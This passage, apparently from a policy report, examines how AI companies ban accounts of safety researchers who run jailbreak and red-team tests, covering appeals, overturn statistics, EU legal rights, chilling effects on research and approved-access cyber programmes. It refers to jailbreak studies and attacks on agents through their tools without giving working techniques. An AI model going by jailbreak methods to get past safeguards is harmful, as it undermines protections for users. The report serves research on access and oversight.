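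The companies describe their appeal procedures on their help pages, but most evidence of how appeals work in practice comes from complaints on forums. Users who get their accounts back quickly have little reason to post, so the forums probably make appeals look worse than they are.

### What the notice contains

An appeal is easier to write if the user knows what they did wrong, and OpenAI's notices often leave this out. A user who lost an account in December 2025 published the email in a forum post, *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it had "identified activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" and was ending access immediately. The email gave the account's ID but did not cite a rule, date or message. The user assumed the ban was a system error because the outside page handling their identity check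 had crashed while they were trying to complete it.

Other users learn at least the category of the alleged violation. *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"* reports the same label that the security researcher log4j received, denies any malicious activity and asks for a person to review whatever triggered the ban. The category narrows the possibilities but does not identify the request that led to the ban.

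A safety researcher who doesn't know the reason for a ban has to decide whether to mention jailbreak tests in the appeal. Explaining the tests means admitting to them, when the ban may have been about a shared API key or a payment problem. If the researcher doesn't mention them, the reviewer may see a long series of harmful requests with no explanation.

### Filing the appeal

To appeal an Anthropic ban, a user must log in to Claude with the banned account and fill out a form. The Safeguards team, which also enforces the rules, reviews the form. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. Users whose organisation is on hold can press a "Request a review" button instead, and people who want to dispute a warning have to send an email.

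A post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* describes a whole organisation losing access in April 2026. The writer called the appeal form "a black hole" and was still waiting after a day and a half, which is short for an appeal but long for a business that has stopped working. The staff didn't know what had caused the ban and wondered whether it was conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites.

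OpenAI asks users to appeal through the link in the email that announced the ban, through a web form if they can't open that email, or through the help-centre chat if they never received one. OpenAI asks for the account's ID numbers and any relevant context about how the person used the service, so a researcher can describe an experiment in the appeal. OpenAI says only that it will respond "as promptly as possible".

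OpenAI also reserves some discretion over the review. It says on its content moderation page that it "may reassess" a decision in light of new information and will reverse the penalty if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action, but its only example is submitting plainly unfounded notices, so an honest appeal should be safe.

Google gives restricted users a link to appeal, but there is less evidence about what happens next. The available reports concern Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user who discovered a suspension on 22 April 2026 says they appealed through a Google Form and were told the account would be restored within 24 to 72 hours, but were still waiting after more than 90. They had found an outside coding program connected to the account, disconnected it and promised to follow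 the rules.

Other paying customers complained in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* that Google had banned them without warning for connecting outside tools. They asked Google to temporarily slow down heavy users instead of banning them. None of these people describes testing a model's safety, but researchers often run experiments with the same kind of software, so they could lose access too.

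### Who reads it, and whether a refused user can try again

OpenAI describes its review process most fully in its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the report, an automated system records each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the accounts of repeat violators. Human reviewers have typically judged each violation the system counts. People who lose their accounts can "generally" appeal, and a human agent reviews the appeal.

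If that description still holds, software may make the final decision to close an account, but a person has usually judged the messages that led to the closure, and a person reads the appeal. However, the report covers February to December 2024, before OpenAI introduced the biology and hacking checks that are most likely to catch safety researchers.

Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, Haruhi968 (2026) describes losing a $200-a-month ChatGPT account, used mainly for research and coding, while preparing a paper for AAAI, a large AI conference. OpenAI rejected the first appeal after five days. An AI agent closed a separate support case as a duplicate within minutes, and OpenAI rejected a second appeal within seconds.

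A person could have read the first appeal even though the second was rejected quickly. OpenAI's first rejection said it would "no longer consider additional requests", so software could have rejected repeat appeals automatically after a person decided the original one. The five-day wait is consistent with human review, but the appeal could also have been sitting in a queue. OpenAI explained neither rejection, so Haruhi968 had no way to find out.

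An OpenAI employee has confirmed that a refused appeal can be final. In the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), the employee, signing as "Mark G.", told the banned user that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand and that support could not reverse the decision or start a second review. Anthropic's help page has no information on whether a refused user can appeal again.

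Allowing only one appeal seriously limits researchers. They may need several attempts to explain a deception experiment to someone who has never seen one, and if they learn the reason for the ban only from the rejection, they can't address it in another appeal.

### Data and money

Anthropic lets banned users export at least some of their data. The computer science student who lost an OpenAI account in June 2026 reported being locked out of debugging conversations, discussions of papers and experiment notes.

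Billing can continue after a ban. The organisation that Anthropic banned in April 2026 paid separately for a chat subscription and an API account, both run by the same administrators. According to the post, the API kept working and Anthropic sent a renewal bill after the suspension, but the administrators could not check their usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

OpenAI's terms rule out most refunds, and users have trouble getting an answer about exceptions. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, Balakhonov, a developer in Britain, asked for a refund of an unused Pro subscription, and an OpenAI representative sent him to the appeal form and the support address. Madbaron also asked for a refund, and Mark G. passed the question to a specialised team. *Billing and account appeal help*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, directs billing problems to support and bans to the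 appeal link, so a banned customer who wants a refund may have to pursue two requests at once.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to appeal | A form behind the banned account's login | A link in the notice, or a web form | A link to a form |
| Who reviews | The Safeguards team | A human agent, according to the 2024 EU report | Unclear |
| Time | No deadline, and a warning of delays | "As promptly as possible" | One user reports a promise of 24 to 72 hours, which Google missed |
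| Reasons | A general phrase, in cases that users have published | OpenAI "may" give details; some notices name a category | Google promises notice of a confirmed violation |
| Second appeal | Unclear | No, once the decision is final | Unclear |
| Data | Export, sometimes limited | Users report losing their conversations | Unclear |
| Money | One user got back the subscription but not the API payments | No refunds except where the law requires them | Unclear |

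### How often Anthropic overturns a ban

Anthropic publishes its numbers of bans, appeals and overturned bans every six months. The first three columns of figures below are its rounded totals, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
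| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

For the first 18 months, almost every appeal failed. In 2026, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next, while reversals grew about 25-fold, so appeals were about three times as likely to succeed as before.

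Anthropic gives no explanation for the jump. It may have banned more people by mistake, perhaps because of a new classifier or a stricter threshold. Its reviewers may have become more willing to admit errors. One large mistake could also account for much of the increase, if Anthropic restored thousands of people at once after they appealed. More generous reviews would help researchers, but correcting a single fault would not improve the chances on appeal of someone whose prompts really did look like an attack.

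The bans in the table may not all be of the same kind. Anthropic described its figures for late 2024 and early 2025 as enforcement against breaches of its usage policy. For late 2025, it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. If the count widened along with the description, the later totals include many people banned for their location. The change in description can't by itself explain the jump in the overturn rate in 2026, since the rate was still only 3.3% in late 2025.

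### Why these are not error rates

The 10.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. Someone who lost two years of work because of a filter's mistake has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with 500 accounts can open another one.

No one appealed about 11 million of the bans Anthropic issued in early 2026. In total, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones turned out to be, or about 42,000 if they were all correct. The published figures are compatible with both totals. This range assumes that Anthropic's reviewers were always right, but they may have upheld some mistaken bans or restored some accounts that were rightly banned.

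Dividing overturns by all bans gives a much smaller figure, 0.37%, which is no more reliable as an error rate. Closing a million automatically created accounts adds a million bans and almost no appeals, so a company's error rate appears to fall even if it treats real customers exactly as before. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes whose owners never appealed, overturns would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million, eight times the published ratio.

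The periods may also not match, since Anthropic could receive an appeal in June and decide it in July, and it doesn't explain whether two appeals from one person count once or twice. The missing breakdown by reason matters more, because someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may be able to prove they were somewhere else, while someone banned for jailbreaking can't disprove it if the prompts are in the log.

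An accurate error rate for bans would still leave out the cases that matter most to safety researchers, because a ban for an unauthorised jailbreak test would count as correct even if the research was valuable and harmed nobody.

Researchers are also too few to affect the published totals much. If Anthropic had banned 300 of them in early 2026 and later restored all their accounts, they would have accounted for fewer than one in 100 overturned bans. If it had restored none, the percentages would be almost the same.

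### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's reports under the Digital Services Act cover only users in the EU, so they don't give a worldwide rate to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI publishes the counts, including complaints and out-of-court disputes, in data files and explains them in a cover letter.

OpenAI's counting rules make it hard to tell from its data how often bans are reversed. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI explains that it may take several actions over one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, and reports each separately. Its suspension figures also include warnings. OpenAI cautions that the figures may not be comparable between services or years.

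The report covers ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The API isn't on the list, so a research group that lost only its API access might not appear in the figures.

According to the 2024 report, all the moderation OpenAI undertook on its own initiative that year was based on its own terms, not on a finding that the content was illegal. Users who contested those decisions were therefore arguing about OpenAI's rules, including its rules on safeguards.

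### The wrongful suspensions of June 2026

OpenAI has also reversed bans without waiting for an appeal. It acknowledged in a notice on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It didn't give the number of accounts or the cause.

*Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the notice on the outage-tracking site Pingoru, includes the times. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC on 5 June and disclosed the wrongful suspensions about two hours later. It declared all services recovered at 16:09, then spent the evening restoring subscriptions and credits and emailing the people affected. At 21:19 it was still finding more affected people. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began investigating.

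For most of the people affected, this was probably a faster and more generous remedy than an appeal, since OpenAI found the accounts itself and dealt with the money too. It also shows another weakness of appeal statistics, which may leave out mistaken bans that a company reverses without an appeal.

People whom OpenAI missed had a harder time. The computer science student was still locked out days later. The student recorded the ban at 17:53 UTC on 5 June, after OpenAI had first declared the services recovered, so it could have been a late result of the incident or an ordinary ban that happened the same afternoon.

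rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, also reported receiving a ban email on 5 June. An OpenAI employee confirmed the known issue on the forum and asked rvarella to open a support ticket. rvarella answered that they already had, and that support had sent the standard advice to appeal. They had appealed too, and received what they described as an automated rejection.

Madbaron claimed that appealing quickly had made things worse, because OpenAI restored people who had waited but not those whose appeals it had already refused. Support told Madbaron that it could not re-review a final decision and understood the frustration, "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place". That wording suggests that early appeals were a recognised problem. But Mark G. later wrote that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension, which would make it a separate case. It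 is unclear from the thread whether an early refusal stopped anyone from being restored.

The forum posts also disagree about the date. Mark G. placed the mass suspension on 5 July, probably a slip for 5 June. Madbaron remembered a Thursday, which matches the day before 5 June but not the day before 5 July, a Saturday.

Haruhi968 blamed the ban on an OpenAI incident on 25 June, but the statement about incorrect suspensions that Haruhi968 quoted comes from OpenAI's notice of 5 June. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes the 25 June fault as wrongly cancelled subscriptions. The fault also affected login, so some people may have had trouble getting in, but OpenAI did not report wrongful suspensions that day. The evidence that Haruhi968's ban was part of a known error is therefore weak.

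### A ban reversed within hours

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents, citing "suspicious" activity. According to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, he posted a picture of the notice on X. The post spread widely, and a few hours later he announced that he had his account back.

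Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger's account for suspicious activity* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer replied publicly and offered to help. Steinberger worked at OpenAI, a competitor, and had criticised Anthropic for making subscribers pay separately through the API to use OpenClaw, which their ordinary subscriptions had previously covered.

The reversal came after the publicity, but that doesn't prove the publicity caused it. Anthropic might have noticed a false alarm and corrected it within hours anyway. The engineer's public offer makes it plausible that the post brought the case to someone who could act on it sooner than the appeal form would have. Steinberger got an answer faster than the organisation that was still waiting after a day and a half that same month, but two cases are far too few to establish that famous users get better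 treatment.

If publicity helps get a ban reversed, it probably helps a professor with a large following on X much more than a graduate student with 80 followers. Someone testing a model's biological knowledge may also not want to publish the prompts that led to the ban.

### Appeal rights in the European Union

People in the EU have some legal rights, mainly under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), but it is unclear how far these protect someone banned from a chatbot.

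Article 17 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to provide "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions, including suspending or closing an account. OpenAI's December 2025 notice included no rule, date or message, so it would be hard to call specific. But the user did not say where they lived, so the Act may not have applied.

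The duty applies when the company objects to information the user provided because it is illegal or against the terms. A ban over jailbreak prompts seems to fit this description. A ban over an unsupported location or a suspicious payment fits less well, because the company is not objecting to anything the user wrote.

Article 20 gives users a free internal complaint procedure. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't rest on automation alone. OpenAI would have broken this rule if the article applied to Haruhi968's account and Haruhi968 was right that software had decided everything. Under Article 21, a user can then take the dispute to an independent body approved by a national regulator. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) puts the legal time limit at 90 days in normal cases. The body's decision doesn't bind the company.

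The two complaint rights apply to online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, as social networks do. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't distributed to anyone. OpenAI's store for user-made GPTs is a much clearer example of a platform, so someone whose GPT was removed from it has a stronger claim to these rights than a researcher who sent jailbreak prompts in a private chat.

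Anthropic and OpenAI claim only partial coverage under the Act. Anthropic says that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within it, and reports data only for those. In a 2025 letter, OpenAI invites users to challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Neither company explains in these documents whether a ban for private prompts qualifies, which leaves a suspended researcher unsure whether to cite the Act.

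The European Commission recently placed ChatGPT under closer supervision by classifying it as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that it is the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2026. Anthropic calculated that its EU audience was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

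The classification probably won't help banned researchers directly. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) lists assessing and reducing systemic risks (broad harms the service might cause) among the additional duties. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives January 2027 as the deadline for complying. These duties concern ChatGPT's effects on society, and the complaint rights still depend on whether the service counts as an online platform.

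Experience with other services suggests that the complaint rights matter where they apply. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the largest platforms' reports for late 2025, finds that 39.1% of decided complaints led to a reversal. The rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

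Anthropic's 10.6% is near the bottom of that range, but the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the platforms' decisions concerned single posts or product listings, which are easier to restore than an account with a long history of flags. Platforms also receive complaints from ordinary people who want a post back, while some people who appeal to an AI company are fraudsters.

Few users take their appeal to an outside body. The same blog analysis counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in late 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Users won 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but some of these wins were procedural, so they don't all show that the platform was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that platforms often fail to supply the disputed content, and that the centre then decides in the user's favour by default. The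 report singles out account suspensions as an area where platforms need to cooperate more.

The same problem would probably arise with a suspended safety researcher. An outside body would need the prompts, the flags and the rule the company applied, and only the company has all of them. Appeals Centre Europe is also set up for a different kind of dispute. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes it as a Dublin-based appeals body for social media users and reports that it received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of which it found to be within its scope. A researcher banned from Claude or ChatGPT might have to find another approved body that accepts disputes with AI companies, and even if the researcher won, the company would be free to ignore the decision.

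## Does fear of bans change which experiments are tried?

Fear of bans has probably changed some researchers' experiments, but nobody has measured how often. A chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful and useful work because they fear a penalty, is hard to count because abandoned experiments leave no record. It would do serious damage only if researchers feared bans, changed their experiments as a result, and therefore missed something important. There is fair evidence of fear, thin evidence of changed experiments, and almost no evidence about what researchers missed.

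### How many researchers are afraid

The main evidence that researchers fear bans is the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues. They describe many researchers as "tentative" about red teaming OpenAI's models and report that some fear losing their accounts or being sued for running tests or publishing the results. Like their reports of suspensions, this comes from informal conversations with colleagues, and they don't say how many people told them this.

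The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were deterred, so it may miss the most frightened researchers. It could also exaggerate fear, because the authors were arguing for protection and may have talked mostly to colleagues who had run into trouble.

More than 350 researchers and professionals signed an open letter supporting the paper's proposal. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum from two groups that lobbied for legal protection, treats the number of signatures as a sign of widespread concern. The letter shows that the concern extended well beyond the paper's 23 authors. But signing a letter takes little effort, and people may support protection for others without having changed their own experiments.

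Some researchers probably fear bans more than others. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) told an audience of AI safety researchers that many of them had connections to leading labs, while "less elite" colleagues worried about losing their accounts. He added that some might also worry about their chances of being hired by those companies. If he is right, the fact that well-known professors publish jailbreaks under their own names is weak evidence of how safe a graduate student feels.

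Later publications have mostly repeated the 2024 claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier work for its statement that implied threats of bans suppress safety research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites the 2024 paper for the risk of losing access. Nobody seems to have published a survey or interviews from 2025 or 2026 on whether red-teamers fear bans, so it is unclear whether the fear has grown along with the number of bans.

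*Testing the Black Box* (2026) extends the argument to people who test health chatbots. These researchers want to use the same website as patients, but the companies' terms restrict large-scale automated testing there. The paper warns that platforms may respond to violations by closing accounts, blocking IP addresses or suing, and that these risks make it difficult to do such research openly. Because it bases this list of penalties on earlier work about web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, it is better evidence that researchers have reason to worry than that companies have punished them.

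### Researchers who say they did less

Two people or teams have said specifically that a ban, or the risk of one, limited their work. Both statements reached the US Copyright Office in 2024, while it was considering a proposal to exempt AI testers from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

*Masterkey*, a 2024 jailbreak paper by Deng and colleagues quoted in the memorandum to the Copyright Office, says the experiment was kept small "due to the rate limit and account suspension risks" of repeated jailbreak attempts. This is the most direct evidence that fear of bans shrank an experiment, but the rate limit alone might have kept it small, because it caps how many requests an account can send.

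The other is from Tim Boucher, the artist who lost his Midjourney account after publicising a flaw that produced nude images. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, he says he cannot continue the research and is "extremely reluctant" to do similar work on any platform, even if Midjourney restored his account. He says his main reason is fear of copyright liability, because he believed that opening a second account to check whether Midjourney had fixed the flaw could break the law. The Copyright Office later concluded that section 1201 did not cover this, but a mistaken belief that it does can still deter researchers.

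In Boucher's account, the ban itself stopped him from testing Midjourney further, while the chilling effect was his reluctance to test other companies' products, which he could still access.

At the hearing on the exemption (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024), Longpre testified that researchers he had spoken to were losing accounts and feared liability, even though they paid for access and were doing academic work in good faith. Opponents found the evidence thin. David Taylor, who represented the body that licenses copy protection for DVDs, complained that there were too few examples, while earlier requests about security research had offered "example after example". He was mainly complaining about which legal violations were at issue, but his complaint also applies to the chilling effect, because the public record contains only a handful of cases of it.

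Morgan Reed, who leads a trade association for app developers, argued that a company should be free to block testers who have not contacted it in advance, because it cannot tell them from malicious hackers. On this view, companies cannot keep attackers out without deterring some researchers. Reed also said that testing for bias was critical, so he and the researchers disagreed more about how to do the testing than about whether it was valuable.

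In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended denying the exemption and found that companies' control over their closed systems, not section 1201, inhibited the research. This finding gives some support to the claim about bans, since closing accounts is one way companies exercise that control. But the Office was considering whether copyright law was to blame, and did not try to measure how much research the companies' control had prevented.

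### Four changes that fear might explain

Longpre and colleagues describe four patterns in safety research that they attribute at least partly to worry about the consequences, though each could also arise without that worry.

Many researchers start only after seeing others do similar work, then keep to what those others did. Someone afraid of a ban would behave this way, because a published study whose authors kept their accounts suggests that others can run the same test without losing theirs. But scientists in every field follow precedents, since an earlier paper gives them a method to copy and a result to compare with.

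**Choosing milder tests.** Researchers may prefer attacks that produce text over those that produce images or involve tools, which let a model act on other systems. Reid Southen and Boucher both tested image generators and lost their accounts, so avoiding images would have been a reasonable precaution. But text is also cheaper to generate and easier to grade, and agents that use tools were much less common in early 2024.

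When researchers do not know what they may publish, some share their findings only with close contacts. Others then cannot reproduce the result, and the public may hear about a flaw late or not at all. A researcher might also keep a working jailbreak private to avoid helping attackers. Longpre also said in his talk that academics feel the opposite pressure, because they want to post their findings on Twitter before a rival does.

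Most red teaming in 2024 targeted Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's models. Longpre and colleagues explain that researchers could run Llama on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. This fits the idea that fear of bans affects which models researchers test. OpenAI's popularity fits poorly, because OpenAI had suspended researchers too. They attribute its popularity to the models' quality, API and large user base, and describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Researchers apparently accept some risk when a model is important enough and punishment seems unlikely.

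### The experiments that people still run

Researchers have continued to publish studies that attack closed models. *aiXamine* (2026) reports more than 5,000 tests of the safety, security and privacy of 121 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accessed through APIs. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes attacks on agents built on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, including attacks that work through the agents' tools. Even if fear of bans once kept researchers from testing tool use, some now test it.

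These papers show that fear of bans hasn't driven all researchers away from closed models, but it may still have deterred some. If 100 teams had planned such tests and 30 had given up, readers would see 70 papers and could easily miss the problem. Some of the teams that published may also have had a company's permission, which would make their papers poor evidence about researchers without it.

Recent papers that explain why they left out a closed model, or tested it less, often give reasons unrelated to bans. *Masterkey* is an exception, but it dates from early 2024.

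Refusals and filters are one such reason. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. It reports that safety constraints in the APIs ended many runs early, which limited testing of Claude and other GPT models. *PACEbench* (2025), a study of models' hacking ability, found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o occasionally rejected requests and returned empty plans, while the researchers could complete the full set of tests on other companies' models.

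Cost can steer researchers away from a closed model or towards one. *PACEbench* used Claude 3.7 instead of the newer Claude 4 because the older model did better in preliminary tests and the newer one cost too much to run repeatedly. Claude 3.7 is also closed, so cost did not push the team towards a downloadable model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that downloadable models can require substantial computing power and expertise, while companies offer some closed models cheaply or free.

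The same paper argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates and compares models. Someone who accepts that argument would choose a downloadable model regardless of how companies treated researchers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of whether models endorse users' false medical claims, used five downloadable models for similar reasons. The researchers wanted the same model versions and setup across 1.2 million trials, and they needed the models' complete reasoning, which the companies hide. They also cited health privacy rules, which encourage hospitals to run models on their own computers.

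*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators also lack money, staff and information. A team that cannot afford to run an experiment would gain little from a promise not to suspend its account.

Methods sections probably understate how much fear of bans affects researchers' choices. Researchers who write that they feared a ban, like those who complain of one, admit to a test that may have broken the rules. They can instead report that a model refused too often, which is an ordinary technical problem. A few papers aren't enough to show how much fear goes unreported.

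### The Facebook precedent

An older example of researchers depending on a company for access comes from social media. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. They had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook said the extension collected data in breach of its terms.

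The researchers lost access to Facebook's archive of adverts and to its tool for studying how posts spread. Edelson said the decision also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project. The ban therefore interrupted the work of people Facebook had not accused of anything, and a ban on a laboratory's shared account could do the same today.

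The case shows the harm of a ban, but not how many other researchers dropped their plans after hearing about it. Longpre and colleagues report that suspensions, legal letters and general fears of liability have discouraged social media research, but they don't say how many studies were abandoned.

AI researchers are in a weaker position than the Ad Observatory because nobody else sees a chatbot's answers to their test prompts, whereas the Ad Observatory's volunteers could still see adverts on Facebook and pass them on. But AI researchers can often switch to a downloadable model, and there was no downloadable copy of Facebook.

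### What goes undiscovered

How much is lost when a researcher drops an experiment depends on whether someone else runs it or a substitute gives the same answer. After his suspension, Boucher could no longer check whether Midjourney had fixed its flaw, but a second journalist verified that the problem persisted, so the public still found out. Learning whether the company fixed it later would depend on another tester being willing to look.

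Downloadable models are a partial substitute for closed ones. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks* also found aspects of the weakness it studied in the two closed models it managed to test, though GPT-3.5-turbo gave more severe answers than GPT-4o. An experiment on a downloadable model might therefore have shown that the weakness was widespread, but not how badly it affected each closed product.

Even a paid API can be a poor substitute for the product the public uses. *Testing the Black Box* warns that API studies can miss behaviour that depends on a user's stored history or on safety measures built into the chat interface. If researchers avoid the consumer website because of its terms, they may never see the advice patients receive.

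Companies test their own products, and some pay outsiders to help, which reduces the loss. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says contracted testers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models. It presents this as a risk and gives no example of an assessor who held something back.

Longpre and colleagues argue that penalties discourage honest researchers from studying the same flaws that malicious users exploit. The argument is persuasive for flaws that attackers can find easily, because terms of service are less likely to deter a determined criminal than a student. It is weaker where bans do stop attackers, or where a published test would show them a flaw they had missed. Nobody has identified a serious flaw that stayed hidden because a researcher was afraid to look for it. Doing so would be very hard, because it would require knowing what the missing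 experiment would have found.

### A study that could separate the causes

A modest first step would be to interview researchers who have published red-teaming papers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found 433 such papers in a June 2025 search and reviewed 76 of them in detail, recording how each defined a harmful answer. Another team could record which models each paper tested, whether the tests involved tools, and any reason given for leaving a model out, then interview the researchers in confidence about tests they had dropped. If more of them blamed bans in private than in print, the published reasons would understate the fear of bans.

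This would still miss everyone who gave up before writing a paper, but a controlled experiment could include them. Suppose a university recruits 400 people who study AI safety, including some who use only downloadable models. First, each describes the five experiments they would most like to run if the companies' rules didn't exist. The university then holds four separate draws, each giving a random half of the 400 one kind of help.

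| Help given to a random half | What it would reduce |
|---|---|
| A company's written promise not to suspend them for the planned tests | Fear of a ban |
| Free credits | Cost |
| Looser filters | Refusals and blocked requests |
| A fixed version of the model, kept available | Changes that spoil repeat experiments |

Because the draws are separate, people would be spread across all sixteen combinations of help, with some getting credits without the promise and others the promise without credits. A year later the university would ask everyone which of their planned experiments they had run on a closed model. If people with the promise had run more of them, whatever other help they got, fear of bans had been holding some people back. If only the credits made a difference, money was probably the obstacle.

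With 200 researchers on each side of every comparison, the study could detect only fairly large effects. If 30% of researchers without the promise ran a planned test on a closed model, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 44% among those with the promise, but would probably miss a rise to 35%.

The university could also measure lost knowledge by asking specialists to count the new and serious flaws the researchers found, without knowing what help each researcher had received. If the promise led to more experiments but not to the discovery of more such flaws, fear would have been changing researchers' behaviour without much reducing public knowledge.

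To honour the promise, the company would have to know which accounts had it. It must not know who else was in the study, or its staff might treat those people leniently and the study would then underestimate the ordinary risk of a ban. A company would also probably not promise immunity for tests about biological weapons, so the results would not cover that research, where fear of a ban may well be strongest.

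## Do approved-access programmes remove the risk?

Approved-access programmes make it less likely that a company will block legitimate security work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises members that it won't suspend them. In these programmes, the company checks who a user is and what they plan to do, then loosens some safeguards for them. The best-documented programmes cover hacking. They offer little to people who study jailbreaks or deception, because those researchers mostly need permission to run a test, not weaker filters.

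### The programmes for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. In August the company added two levels of access, Blue and Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. Many people who defend computer systems had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

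Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Both companies limit membership to authorised work, such as testing a system the member owns or has permission to attack.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults on an eligible paid plan; organisations | Identity, purpose and trustworthiness; individuals also need a physical security key | Refusals of defensive work on some general models |
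| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Refusals on more general models; access to specialised hacking models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, security work, account security | Blocks on work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
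| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus proof of a testing team or firm | Blocks on authorised attacks and on building attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Blocks on authorised attacks against critical systems such as power grids |

The difference between standard and approved access can be very large. CafeF reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Only members of the Red tier can use those abilities in their work, and individuals cannot currently apply for Red.

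Individuals in OpenAI's Blue tier get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher testing Astra's hacking ability therefore faces the same filters as any other customer. Anthropic is more generous, because Defense Access covers its Mythos models, which it first released only to a few vetted partners.

Approval doesn't automatically cover everything a member does. Daybreak is off until OpenAI's members switch it on. Anthropic treats a person's Claude account and their API account as separate organisations, and each needs its own approval. If a researcher approved only for the chat app ran 500 hacking tests through the API, Anthropic would treat them as coming from an ordinary customer.

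Members could also use OpenAI's switch to measure how much the safeguards hold back, by sending the same request with standard and with reduced safeguards and comparing the responses. But they would need to consider OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety tests, which still applies to them.

### Proving who you are

Both companies use Persona to check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and may require a live selfie. Student cards and employee badges don't count. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on this data.

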